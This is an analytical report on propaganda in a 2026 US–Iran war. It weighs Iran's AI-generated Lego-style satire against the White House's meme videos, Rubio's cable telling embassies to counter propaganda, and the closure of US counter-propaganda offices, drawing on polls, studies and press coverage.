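Enjoying satire may even make it less persuasive. In *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025) gave 679 Americans and 675 Dutch people one of three articles: a satire adapted from *The Onion* that mocked McDonald's for advertising healthier food, a straight report on the same campaign, or an article about Adidas. Readers of the satire distrusted McDonald's more than readers of the straight report did, but no more than readers of the Adidas article, so the satire may only have cancelled the good publicity in the straight report. The researchers had also expected amusement to make the satire more persuasive, but it weakened the effect. The viewers most amused by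 the Lego films may therefore not be the ones most persuaded by them.

AI video doesn't seem to add much persuasive force either. *Let’s Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI images, a plain long text and a short text. The video changed people's feelings and policy preferences no more than the plain long text did, and was marginally weaker than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest effect. All three longer versions had more effect than the short text, so the amount of detail mattered more than the use of video.

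That result applies only to people who are already paying attention. Participants in an experiment read the long text because the researchers ask them to, whereas hardly anybody on TikTok would read one from an Iranian propagandist. The video's advantage is that people watch it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has a similar limitation. Conversations with an AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the researchers had paid people to take part, and they suggest that outside the laboratory the main difficulty may be getting people to engage. Iran's satirists had solved that problem, but they did not obviously have a sustained, responsive argument to offer once they had the viewer's attention.

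The petition study also found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were uncorrelated. Polls could therefore miss some of the films' influence, because the films could have led people to do things, such as share a clip or join a protest, without changing their answers about the war. Nobody has measured whether the films affected behaviour in this way.

### The dispute over who won

In late March Darren Linvill, a director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told the New York Times that the Iranians were "winning the propaganda war." The paper's report, *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*, by Myers, Hsu and Thompson, noted that the impact was hard to measure but that experts thought Iran had stoked unease about the war. The Economist wrote that a "murderous dictatorship appears to be winning the propaganda battle" against the home of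 Hollywood. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* argued more narrowly that Trump was speaking only to his base and that Iran's films did more to address the concerns of most Americans.

Saying that Iran was "winning" can mean several things, and the best-supported is the weakest, that its satire drew attention. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup* calls the Lego-style clips an unqualified success "for the attention it gained from around the world", which is hard to dispute. It then treats them as proof that a weaker state can win a propaganda war, without citing any measure of opinion. By the same reasoning, the White House would also be a winner, since its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, cited some two billion impressions for pro-war content as a sign of public support while polls showed a majority against the war.

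Noah Rothman dissented in the conservative magazine National Review. In *The Economist Swoons over Iranian ‘Slopaganda’*, he argued that Iran had lost its air force, its navy and much of its leadership, and that its admirers were consoling themselves with memes. The films' command of American culture did not impress him, because AI models learn from Western material and can easily supply American cultural references. He also thought the films flattered people who already despised Trump, including the Economist's own writers.

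*Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives some support to Rothman's last point. It examined 9,000 posts from the feeds of 19 Bluesky accounts that behaved like earlier Iranian operations, though CSIS could not prove that Iran ran them. Posts that played on American divisions spread best, averaging 150 reposts, compared with 45 for posts about Iranian strength. But the accounts' material mostly circulated within separate communities, which is a poor way to convert anyone. CSIS's conclusion that the United States was losing ground in the battle for "hearts and minds" goes beyond its data, which measure sharing rather than persuasion.

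Rothman's military argument is weaker, because a country can lose its navy and still persuade people. He was also writing before the war settled into a stalemate in which Iran could still threaten shipping. He showed that the people praising the films had little reason to think the films had persuaded anyone, but he had no evidence that they had failed to.

American polls can't settle Linvill's claim, because it wasn't only about Americans. He told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that the White House aimed its memes at Trump's base while Iran was fighting "a global war". Sikora and Bodnar likewise think Iran's greatest success was to recast itself abroad as a witty underdog, but they infer this from engagement on X. Iran's embassy in South Africa went from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000 in 50 days. Polls of South Africans from before and after the war would show whether they had come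 to think better of Iran or just found its embassy funny.

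## The White House's own war videos

From the first week of the war, the White House posted short videos that combined real footage of strikes on Iran with scenes from video games, Hollywood films and sport. Two each drew more than twice as many views as any Iranian official's post in the war's first 50 days. The videos are the main evidence against calling the American response muted, although most probably weren't a response to Iran.

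### The clips of March 2026

The White House put the videos on X, TikTok and Instagram. It posted so many that The Wall Street Journal's *Inside the White House's Meme Strategy to Sell the Iran War* could draw on more than 100 of its wartime video posts. These are the best documented:

| Posted | Borrowed material | Caption | Reported views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The song "Macarena" | "Operation Epic Fury" | 18 million |
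| 4 March | *Call of Duty* | "Courtesy of the Red, White & Blue" | 58 million |
| 5 March | *Iron Man*, *Gladiator*, *Top Gun*, *Braveheart* | "Justice the American Way" | 64 million |
| By 6 March | *SpongeBob SquarePants* | "Unrelenting. Unapologetic" | 9 million |
| 6 March | *Grand Theft Auto* | A list of war aims, then "Locked in" | – |
| 6 March | Baseball home runs | "Pure American dominance" | – |
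| 6 March | American football tackles | "Touchdown" | – |
| About 12 March | Ten-pin bowling | "Strike" | – |

Most of the dates and captions come from Stoddart's *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage* (2026), and those for the baseball and football videos come from The Daily Wire (2026). Three of the view counts come from *Call of Duty and Top Gun memes*, a Reuters report published in The Irish Times on 9 March. The count for "Justice the American Way" comes from Landers's *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war* (2026), which PBS broadcast ten days later. Iran's most-viewed embassy post, the AI video of Jesus slapping Trump, had 24.1 million views.

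The minute-long *Call of Duty* clip opens with an animation from the game that, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Uses Call of Duty 'Killstreak' Footage* (2026), belongs to a hidden reward called Mass Guided Bombs. Footage of real jets and missiles follows, and the game's score for a kill appears after each explosion while a narrator says "We're winning this fight." Stoddart pointed out that nothing in the clip tells viewers which footage is real. The "Macarena" clip had a related fault, because some of its aircraft shots were stock footage from before the war.

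Landers reported on 19 March that the *Call of Duty* clip had been taken down, and 404 Media (2026) also described it as deleted, but neither explained who had removed it or why. The Reuters report of 9 March gave the clip's view count without mentioning a removal, so it was probably removed between those dates. A copyright complaint or a change of mind at the White House would explain the removal equally well.

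A White House official told Politico that the videos had received over 3 billion impressions in four days, according to a report by The Independent that Newswav (2026) republished. That would be more than three times what Iranian officials drew on X in 50 days. But the four clips with published counts total only about 150 million views, a twentieth of the claim. Either many other clips did extremely well or the official was counting something broader, such as every repost.

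### The bowling clip and the Lego films

The White House posted its *Call of Duty*, *Grand Theft Auto* and Hollywood clips before 7 March, when Explosive Media released its first English-language film. The White House had therefore started joking about the war without prompting from the group, and most of its early output can't have been a response to it.

Of the White House's war videos, the bowling clip is the most likely to have been a reply to Iran's trolling. It appeared shortly after Iranian state media shared a Lego-style video that blamed Trump for the Minab school strike and alluded to the Epstein files. According to We Got This Covered's *White House 'strikes back' at Iran with its newfound taste*, the White House never called the bowling clip a response, and the administration declined to comment on the Lego video. Politis' *White House Video Shows Iran as Bowling Pins in War Messaging*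 describes the clip without presenting it as a reply.

The 34-second clip starts with the professional bowler Pete Weber throwing a strike in 2012, then switches to animated pins in a desert, under a banner labelled "Iranian regime officials". According to The Daily Beast, one pin holds a sign reading "We won't stop making nuclear weapons". A ball painted like the American flag smashes the pins, and real bombing footage follows. The timing and the animated characters suggest a reply to Iran's AI trolling, but a bowling joke also follows naturally from the previous week's baseball and football jokes.

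If the clip was a reply, it didn't address the Lego video's accusations. The sign on the pin states the American case about nuclear weapons, and the clip has nothing about the school or Epstein. Sarah Rogers of the State Department did engage with an Iranian theme. 404 Media quoted her comments on X about an AI film that linked victims of American wars, from Native Americans to the schoolgirls of Minab. She called the ideology behind such propaganda "resentment-driven, civilization-skeptical" and obsessed with "cathartic violence". She made an argument, but in academic language that was never likely to spread as far as the film.

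The two countries' videos also differ in structure. Most of the White House clips become predictable because they repeat one joke, in which a bat hits a ball or a cartoon character offers to do something again, and then a target explodes. Explosive Media's films have plots, songs and named villains, which give viewers a story to follow and material to quote. Its animators can also show whatever they like, including the president in tears, while strike footage shows only what the military's cameras recorded.

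404 Media thought the American clips relied too much on knowing particular games, whereas almost everybody recognises Lego. This criticism fits the White House's use of the word "wasted", which appears when a *Grand Theft Auto* player dies, over a strike on what looked like a box truck. It applies much less to SpongeBob or *Iron Man*. The media psychologist Pamela Rutledge, quoted by Bangor Daily News (2026), called such references "cultural containers" that audiences already feel attached to, and thought their humour "lowers defenses". The experiments on satirical news suggest that humour can also weaken a message, because people tend to discount what they take as a joke.

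The choice of target better explains the difference. Everyone knows Trump, so the Iranians could mock his habits, his hand and his quarrels. Few Americans could name an Iranian minister, and the White House didn't try to introduce one. Its clips are more boast than satire, and most don't ridicule anyone in particular. The bowling pins, for example, are interchangeable. The clips also use much less generative AI than the Iranian films, so "slopaganda" describes them poorly.

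### The official defence and the objections

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly gave much the same statement to several news organisations. She said the "legacy media" wanted the White House to apologise for publicising military success, but it would "continue showcasing" the destruction of Iran's missiles, factories and "dreams of owning a nuclear weapon". Axios' *The gamification of war* (2026) also quotes her response to the criticism: "No one is mocking our soldiers".

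Steven Cheung, the communications director, teased the critics. He thanked CNN for showing "all of our banger videos" and posted the *Grand Theft Auto* code that gives a player unlimited ammunition. After the singer Kesha objected to the use of her song, Cheung wrote that this "just gives us more attention and more view counts", according to *In Trump's war messaging, veterans see something new — and disturbing*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald.

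The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the videos had people talking about the war's "tremendous success", according to NBC News Clone's *The White House compares deadly conflict to video games and movies* (2026), an unofficial rewrite of NBC's reporting. If Cheung was right, an unknown share of the views came from people who disliked the videos, and some of the attention came from complaints about them.

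Many of the objections were moral. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who lost both legs in Iraq, responded to the "Justice the American Way" montage by writing that "War is not a f------ video game" and that six Americans were already dead. The montage ends with the phrase "flawless victory" from the game *Mortal Kombat*. The actor Ben Stiller asked the White House to remove a scene it had used without permission from his film *Tropic Thunder*. "War is not a movie," he wrote, in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *White House's bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics* (2026).

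Cupich (2026), in *A Call to Conscience*, explained the harm more fully than the others. The cardinal archbishop of Chicago noted that more than 1,000 Iranians were dead when the montage appeared. A "hit", he wrote, "isn't putting points on the board; it's a grieving family". He also worried that viewers would come to enjoy explosions and stop noticing the human toll.

Veterans made some of the same points but focused more on the troops. Joe Buccino, a retired colonel and former spokesman for US Central Command, told the Post that the clips were "completely diminishing what they're asking the nation to do". Two clips were also badly timed. The White House posted one that mixed explosions with celebrations from the Nintendo game *Wii Sports* on the day a refuelling aircraft crashed and killed six Americans. On 9 March it posted missile strikes set to the rapper Nelly's "Here Comes the Boom",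 a day after news organisations reported on a video of a Tomahawk hitting near the school in Minab.

Some of the president's supporters were also unhappy. Nathan Hughes, whom Trump had pardoned for his part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, asked why the White House was posting "cringe memes" after the school strike and added, "I didn't vote for this." The Daily Beast reported that a senior White House official had privately attacked the war memes too.

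### The videos as counter-messaging

Even if the clips were in terrible taste, Axios judged in mid-March that they had done what the White House wanted, which was to project strength, cause shock and present Trump as a leader who hits hard. They seem much less effective as counter-messaging, which would have required making Iran's message less convincing.

One complaint was that the videos only celebrated force. Roger Stahl, who studies propaganda at the University of Georgia, told PBS that they were a "sizzle reel" of weapons footage with no human beings in it. The description is accurate, and Kelly more or less agreed with it when she talked of highlighting the military's "lethality". Iran's officials and video makers kept insisting that Iran was winning, and the footage of its launchers blowing up in March gave viewers some reason to doubt them. But the footage did nothing to rebut the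 charge that America kills children and bullies weaker countries, and may well have made that charge easier to believe.

The second complaint was that the videos spoke only to people who already supported Trump. *How Iran Won the Meme Wars* (Heer, 2026) described the White House as preaching to "an ever-shrinking choir" while Iran found themes that appealed to very different groups, such as Epstein. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy compared the American videos to in-jokes that keep the members of a group chat together. This is a reasonable reading of the tone, but it is less damaging than it sounds because Trump's supporters were divided. Matthew Baum, a professor of communications at Harvard, told Reuters that the base was "not exactly entirely on board", since Trump had campaigned on staying out of foreign conflicts. By mid-April a fifth of Republicans opposed the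 war and 54% wanted a deal to end it as quickly as possible, according to polls collected in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), the University of Maryland's review.

The White House therefore needed to persuade people on its own side, and videos of explosions set to music were an odd way to do it. John Vick, who runs the conservative group Concerned Veterans for America, said Americans were ready to hear "how and when we achieve victory", but none of the clips explained that.

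The White House offered foreigners even less. In an April Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), analysts said the United States didn't seem to be running the same kind of campaign as Iran. The White House made its memes for Americans, using American television and sport. Baseball and bowling jokes were not going to improve the country's image in South Africa, where Iran's embassy was gaining thousands of followers. James Glassman, who ran public diplomacy under George W. Bush, thought the administration should have been telling Iranians why it was bombing them. He was right that it wasn't doing so, but Iran's internet restrictions would have blocked most such messages.

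Critics also said that the videos gave little reason for the war. The caption on the *Grand Theft Auto* clip did list three aims: destroy Iran's missiles, destroy its navy and make sure it never got a nuclear weapon. But it didn't explain why the attack had to come in February or what would count as finishing. A Quinnipiac poll on 6–8 March, just as the first batch of clips spread, found that 62% of voters thought the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. A month later, 57% told YouGov that they didn't understand Trump's objectives well. Ramsay and Gallagher found no point in the first two months when support rose in response to anything the administration did or said.

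Trump and his cabinet also made the case for war unclear by repeatedly changing their reasons for it, and a 14-second cartoon clip could hardly explain the war more clearly than the president did. Kristopher Purcell, a former Bush aide, contrasted the clips with the months the Bush White House spent making the case for invading Iraq. That White House did put in more effort, but the weapons at the centre of its case didn't exist. One of Trump's officials also criticised Bush-era war communication, telling Politico it was "not great" and citing the 2003 "Mission accomplished" banner.

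### Young Americans as the audience

The administration was fairly open about wanting young viewers. It told PBS that the style was a modern way to reach them, and a senior official told Politico that many young people were "somewhat supportive of this war and our goal is to deliver content to them". Outsiders made the narrower claim that the videos targeted young men. Purcell believed this because young men had swung to Trump in 2024, and the videos' use of first-person shooters and football tackles fits that view.

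The clips may well have reached young men, but nobody seems to have published view counts by age or sex. Malcolm Davis, a 21-year-old student who had worked to get out the vote for Trump, told the Post that the memes were effective because they showed "how strong and powerful America is". He already supported Trump, so his praise doesn't show that the clips converted anyone.

Polls give little sign that the videos won over young people in general. Harvard Political Review's *What Happened to "No New Wars?"* (2026) reported that 18% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought the war was in the country's interest, while 55% thought it was not. According to NBC News Clone, an NBC poll found that two-thirds of voters under 35 thought the United States should not have struck Iran, a larger share than in any other age group. In April, YouGov found less opposition among people over 65 than in any other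 demographic group it reported.

The results for young conservatives are more mixed. In a poll for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, supporters of the war outnumbered opponents by 8 points among Trump voters under 30, compared with 26 points among those aged 30 to 49. PBS News Hour cited a Pew survey in which 49% of Republicans under 30 approved of Trump's handling of the conflict. But *Poll: Young conservatives are the strongest supporters of the war in Iran* (2026), an opinion piece in The Hill, contradicts these findings in its headline. On balance, the evidence suggests that young Republicans supported the war less than older ones did, but the size of the gap is unclear.

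None of these polls isolated young men or asked who had seen the videos. The low support also doesn't prove that the clips backfired. Al-Monitor (2026), carrying a Reuters report from the first days of the war, described young men's support for Trump as already slipping over inflation and harsh immigration enforcement. Support for the war among the young might have been even lower without the clips. The safest conclusion is that the White House found a format young people watch but had no visible success in using it to win their support for the war.

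### From April to the July strikes

In April, Trump's own posts caused as much trouble as the official clips. On 12 April, Orthodox Easter, he shared an AI-generated image that seemed to show him as Jesus healing a sick man. Even Marjorie Taylor Greene, once one of his most loyal allies in Congress, condemned it, and he deleted it the next day. Iran's embassy in Tajikistan may have been alluding to the image when it posted its Jesus video.

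When fighting resumed in July, Trump went back to posting videos of explosions. On 8 July, the day he declared the ceasefire over, he posted several showing blasts across Iran on Truth Social. Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* called his profile a "visual diary of distant violence". Kelly defended him much as she had in March, saying he would "never apologize for honoring the incredible talent of our warfighters".

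When Trump told a rally on 11 March that "We won", footage of strikes could pass for proof. In July each new explosion was a reminder that the war was still going on, and it undercut his efforts to present a way out. Stahl thought that playing up military power had historically worked well to suppress doubts at home, and that it was now "the only hand that he has to play". Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, concluded that Trump seemed to have stopped caring what the wider public thought of the war.

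There appears to be little reporting on the White House's Iran videos after July. The White House may have posted fewer as the war shifted to blockade and sanctions, which offer less to film, or journalists may have stopped finding them remarkable.

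## The State Department's March 2026 cable to embassies

The White House made its war videos for Americans, so answering Iran abroad fell mainly to the State Department. On 30 March 2026 the Guardian reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had signed a cable, a formal instruction to diplomats, telling US embassies and consulates worldwide to push back against foreign propaganda. The cable is good evidence that Washington had noticed the problem, but weaker evidence that it responded, because the cable's tools were better suited to countering lies and hidden networks than jokes, and embassies apparently weren't free to write their own posts about the war.

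### Rubio's instructions

Reuters reviewed the cable a day later. According to Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*, Rubio was concerned with influence operations and falsehoods that "fuel hostility toward American interests". Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, quotes the Guardian's summary of the five goals Rubio set:

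- countering hostile messaging
- expanding access to information
- exposing what adversaries do
- elevating local voices who support American interests
- "telling America's story"

To pursue these goals, embassies were to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders. The Guardian interpreted this as a way to make US-funded messages feel local. Rubio also praised X as "innovative" and recommended its Community Notes, which let users attach corrections or context to posts, along with unspecified AI tools. He told diplomats to coordinate with the military's psychological operations (PSYOP) units. The State Department said it would use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' free expression, Satter reported.

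Rubio defined foreign propaganda partly as messaging that seeks to "shift blame to the United States", according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. That definition covers true accusations as well as false ones. A diplomat who rebutted every Iranian post about the Minab school strike as propaganda would have contradicted the US military's preliminary findings.

Another cable that month encouraged diplomats to work with local Israeli embassies when asking foreign governments to help the United States against Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *Rubio tells diplomats to work with Israel on messaging against Iran* (2026). Joint lobbying might have worked in private with friendly governments, but doing it publicly would have suited Iran, whose supporters kept portraying Trump as Israel's puppet. Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) describes an Explosive Media film that ends with Trump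 planting an Israeli flag on the Capitol dome.

### Psychological operations and the diplomats

PSYOP units write messages for foreign audiences, traditionally to sway enemy soldiers. In 2015 they dropped tens of thousands of leaflets over Islamic State territory in Syria, with a cartoon of new recruits on their way into a meat grinder. PSYOP units have also supported embassies for decades. In the 1990s one unit helped the US embassy in Colombia fight drug trafficking, according to *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Iran.

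After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon began trying to change opinion across whole regions. It set up front news outlets, paid prominent local figures and sometimes funded soap operas. By 2010 it was also using fake social media accounts. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes one effort that went badly wrong.

In the spring of 2020 the US military began a secret campaign against China's influence in the Philippines, where Beijing was offering medical aid. Working from a base in Tampa, Florida, soldiers and contractors ran accounts that posed as Filipinos. Reuters found at least 300 of them on X. The accounts attacked Chinese masks and test kits, then the vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac, which later became the first available in the country. Accounts aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East claimed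 that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pig products.

At least six senior State Department officials responsible for Southeast Asia objected. They argued that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear, and one recalled that the relationship with Manila was already "hanging from a thread". Their opposition might have stopped the plan in earlier years, when the Pentagon needed an embassy's approval to run such operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when targeting China or Russia.

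Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether they led anyone to refuse a vaccine. Facebook staff easily identified the accounts and warned the military in the summer of 2020, but the deceptive posts continued into 2021. By 2024 the Pentagon had withdrawn parts of Esper's order, and commanders again had to work closely with American diplomats in the countries they wanted to influence.

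Rubio's instruction to coordinate may therefore have been partly routine, and it could be useful if it gives an ambassador the chance to stop another Sinovac campaign. The greater risk is to the embassy's reputation, since it will find it harder to openly befriend academics and influencers if people suspect it of sharing their names with a unit known for fake accounts. Rubio didn't explain what he meant by coordination, so it is impossible to tell which outcome was more likely.

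The two institutions also need audiences to believe them for different lengths of time. Uren cites a Politico report that the CIA spread a false story during the war, telling Iranian forces that an American airman stranded in Iran was already leaving by road. The story distracted them from the real rescue. Although the CIA got the credit, he considers the operation a perfect example of military deception, with a specific goal and a small area of operations. The story only had to hold up until the airman was safe, whereas an embassy needs the same people to believe it for years.

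### Testing the tools on "We've lost the keys"

Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe made its joke about the Strait of Hormuz on 5 April, six days after the Guardian revealed the cable, according to Pulse Uganda's *Iranian Embassy in Uganda joins world counterparts in trolling President Trump* (2026). Other embassies quickly joined in. The embassy in South Africa said the key was under the flowerpot, and the one in Bulgaria added that "Epstein's friends need keys". ISD found that the Zimbabwe embassy's post received more than 93,000 likes.

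A Community Note could have done little against the joke about the strait's keys, which made no serious factual claim. It could have added that Iran had reportedly lost track of its own mines, but that would have strengthened the joke. X might not have published a note anyway, because it does so only when raters who usually disagree both find the note helpful. A Bloomberg analysis cited by Uren found that the system usually fails on divisive topics. A coordinated group can also block a note by faking disagreement. A note would have been more useful against the fabricated picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that Iran's embassy in Austria posted, because it could have told readers that the picture was fake.

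All three embassies posted under their own names, so there was no hidden source to expose. AI tools could have alerted American diplomats that the joke was spreading, and perhaps shown them where. That would have helped them decide whether to reply, but they would still have had to work out what to say.

A recruited influencer would also have needed material. If the US embassy in Harare had found a popular Zimbabwean comedian who was willing to help, the best subject would probably have been the price of fuel, since Zimbabwe imports its fuel and drivers would feel the effect of a closed strait. But the audience could easily have blamed the country that started the war. If the embassy had paid the comedian secretly and a journalist had found out, coverage would have focused on the payment. As FDD points out, the State Department has worked with local influencers before, against Islamic State.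 Those influencers had an easier task because they could talk about a group that was murdering people in their own region.

"Telling America's story" would have been awkward that day because the Iranians were answering an expletive-laden threat from Trump, and an American diplomat would have had to defend the threat or ignore it. Within the hour, a diplomat could still have posted the sound argument that ships of every country need to use the strait. Some readers might have agreed and enjoyed the joke anyway. Expanding access to information would have done more for Iranians behind their government's internet restrictions than for foreigners reading English posts on X.

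PSYOP units might have aimed messages at the Iranian sailors enforcing the closure. If those messages had helped reopen the strait, they would have undercut the joke more than any reply, but embassies could do little to help with that military task. Using fake accounts to attack the Iranian embassy in Zimbabwe would have risked giving Iran a real scandal to mock.

None of the published descriptions of the cable mentions humour, even though a better joke is the obvious reply to Iran's one-line jokes. Brandt thought Rubio's instinct was right, but she made much the same complaint in May, writing that Washington still had to reckon with this kind of propaganda.

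### The welcome and the objections

FDD analysts Max Lesser and Kellie McSween welcomed the cable as a "positive step forward". They acknowledged that many of its priorities weren't new, but found it reassuring after Congress defunded the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that used to counter foreign propaganda. They thought embassies were well placed for the work because diplomats know their host country and its prominent people. They also warned that messages that don't fit local attitudes or seem manipulative can backfire.

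FDD's main evidence that the work matters comes from Niger. Russia had been running influence operations there since at least 2020, and after a coup in 2023, a group created by the Russian foreign ministry handed out Russian flags at protests. Niger later ended its military agreement with Washington, which contributed to the loss of an American base that had cost $280 million. The coup makes it hard to say how much the propaganda contributed, and FDD claims only that it helped. The example still supports the cable better than Iran's trolling does, because diplomats could have exposed a Russian ministry posing as Nigerien civil society, and there was no similar deception to expose in the Iranian embassies' posts.

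Uren's objections in Lawfare are partly practical. Uren argued that Rubio was asking individual embassies, many of them probably already dealing with more crises than usual, to take on organised, well-funded campaigns that had been running for years. Rubio had closed the State Department's central office for this work the previous April. Uren added that Community Notes checks individual claims and does very little to identify the campaigns behind them, so it is a poor tool even for some of the covert operations Rubio had in mind.

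Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, objected on principle in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, writing that until recently it would have been almost unthinkable for the State Department to endorse one company's platform by name. American platforms used to resist governments, including their own, and Twitter went to court to fight official demands for data. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, dismantled its moderation teams, and later served in Trump's administration. Klonick saw "circular reasoning" in the government recommending a moderation tool on a platform owned by its former adviser. Satter noted that X's parent company had also just become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and a defence contractor.

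Klonick overstates part of her argument when she describes the cable as an order to coordinate "anti-speech operations" with X. As reported, Rubio told diplomats to use a public feature that adds context to posts without removing them. She also compares the cable with *Murthy v. Missouri*, but that Supreme Court case concerned a more serious accusation, that the Biden administration had worked with platforms to suppress speech.

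But she is right to worry about dependence on X. Musk can change how Community Notes works or which posts X promotes, and an embassy that relies on them can do little about it. People who distrust Musk may also distrust corrections on his platform. X was a sensible place to answer Iranian officials, who posted their jokes there, but the Lego-style films also drew millions of views on TikTok and Instagram, where X's notes can't be attached. Even supporters of the cable wanted diplomats to use more platforms. In the Washington Examiner's *How America can fight back against enemy propaganda* (2026), Lesser and another FDD analyst, Ivana Stradner, urged American diplomats to use Telegram and WeChat, and perhaps even open accounts on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app.

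### What embassies did after March

In April Politico obtained cables that American diplomats in Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia had sent to Washington. According to Aaj News' *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally* (2026), a Pakistani report on the story, the diplomats said that Iran was moving quickly with memes and bots while US embassies could mostly share only messages headquarters had already approved. They asked for more freedom to respond in real time. Globeistan's *Iran’s cunning communication tactics erode US credibility across Muslim world* quotes Politico's stronger claim that embassies had "been instructed not to create original content about the Iran war" for the public.

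If that is accurate, Rubio told embassies to counter hostile messages while the department was stopping them from writing their own messages about the war. The restriction may have come before his cable, and the department may have relaxed it later, but there is no public sign that it did. The restriction was consistent with a February order to remove older posts from the department's X accounts. OPB's *State Department will delete X posts from before Trump returned to office* (2026) interpreted that order as an attempt to control future messaging.

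The rule also made it hard for embassies to use their local knowledge, which was FDD's best reason for giving them the job. A single statement from Washington could hardly address the concerns in both Bahrain and Indonesia. In Bahrain, the diplomats reported a growing belief that Washington had put Israel's security ahead of its Gulf partners' and left the country exposed to Iranian attack. In Indonesia, Iran was appealing to religious solidarity.

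The department had reasons to control embassies' posts closely. A careless joke during ceasefire talks could have embarrassed the negotiators, and an earlier online project had gone badly. In 2018 the department's Global Engagement Center launched the Iran Disinformation Project to expose false Iranian messaging. The project's Twitter account began trolling journalists, activists and academics, and the department shelved the project the following year, according to PolitiFact. That experience is a better argument for choosing and training the people who post than for approving every message in Washington, since a reply that arrives two days after a joke is hardly worth sending.

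The press does not seem to have covered any American embassy's reply to Iran's jokes, and no later cable expanding or revising Rubio's order had come to light by early December. Embassies may still have followed the order, since they could have recruited influencers or met PSYOP officers without leaving any public trace, and short replies on X are easy to overlook. But replies that nobody noticed would have done little against posts with millions of views. Lawrence Cline, a retired army intelligence officer, judged in Small Wars Journal in May that the American effort was "much weaker" than Iran's.

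It is also unclear how much embassies could spend on carrying out the cable. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, told senators in late July that China spent about $40 billion a year on propaganda and influence. "I have $1 billion," she said, adding that most of it went on salaries and "keeping the lights on", according to IANS's *US vows stronger push against Chinese propaganda* (2026). The hearing was on her nomination to run the government's overseas broadcasters, so she may have meant their budget, and the figure does not show what embassies had for this work. She promised more short videos, podcasts and messages in diaspora group chats, but those plans were for the broadcasters.

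In October the State Department said it would reduce staffing at four Middle East embassies after receiving intelligence that Iran had stepped up efforts to target American personnel (ABC News, *US is reducing staffing at 4 Middle East embassies over increased threats*, 2026). The reductions left fewer people in the region to follow Iran's messaging or find anyone who could answer it.

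## Closed counter-propaganda offices and reduced Persian-language broadcasting

In April 2025, Marco Rubio closed the last State Department office that specialised in countering foreign propaganda. In March 2026 he sent a cable telling embassies to take up that work, but he did not restore the staff. The administration had also dissolved the FBI's unit on foreign influence and taken most of Voice of America (VOA), the government's international broadcaster, off the air. Critics saw these cuts as disarmament and linked them to Iran's success online. The United States lost capabilities it could have used in 2026, but most of them would have been little help against English-language jokes from Iranian embassies.

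### The Global Engagement Center and the charge of censorship

President Obama created the Global Engagement Center (GEC) by executive order in March 2016, when Islamic State was recruiting on social media and Washington was struggling to respond. Congress made the centre permanent the next year. After Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 election, Congress also gave it the job of countering foreign states' propaganda and disinformation, according to Defense One's *Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare*.

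The centre mostly did research. It tracked foreign campaigns, gave grants to outside investigators and published findings, including a 2023 report that accused China of spending billions of dollars on disinformation. In June 2024 it announced a group in Warsaw where friendly governments would coordinate their messaging on the war in Ukraine. The centre had about 120 staff and a budget of $61 million a year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Agency Focused on Foreign Disinformation Shuts Down*.

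The centre was never very powerful. Two people who had helped set it up told Defense One that putting it inside the State Department was a fatal error. A White House office could have coordinated the work of other agencies. The centre had no authority over State's regional bureaus, and it needed permission from the officials responsible for a country before it could support a campaign there.

Republicans had accused the GEC for years of censoring and spying on Americans, and in 2023 Elon Musk called it the "worst offender in US government censorship". In December 2024 Musk objected to a spending bill that would have extended its funding, though he didn't single out the GEC. Congress then passed a version without the extension, and the GEC closed on 23 December, while Joe Biden was still president. Part of it survived as the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub, or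 R/FIMI. Rubio closed that too in April 2025, saying the GEC had "actively silenced and censored the voices of Americans".

GEC officials denied this, and Defense One found no evidence that the centre had pressed social media companies to suppress conservative speech. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who helped create the GEC, writes in *America Went Silent — and Iran Won the Meme War* that a federal appeals court found no evidence that GEC officials had coerced or influenced the platforms. He appears to mean a 2023 ruling in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Supreme Court threw out that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether any agency had broken the law.

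A congressional staffer suggested to Defense One that the censorship accusation arose from the centre's grants to companies such as Graphika, which reports on foreign influence campaigns. Funding such research is not censorship, but an official report on foreign propaganda can make Americans who repeat that propaganda appear to be helping a foreign government. Any office that monitored Iran's satire would have faced this problem immediately.

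### Cuts at the FBI, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

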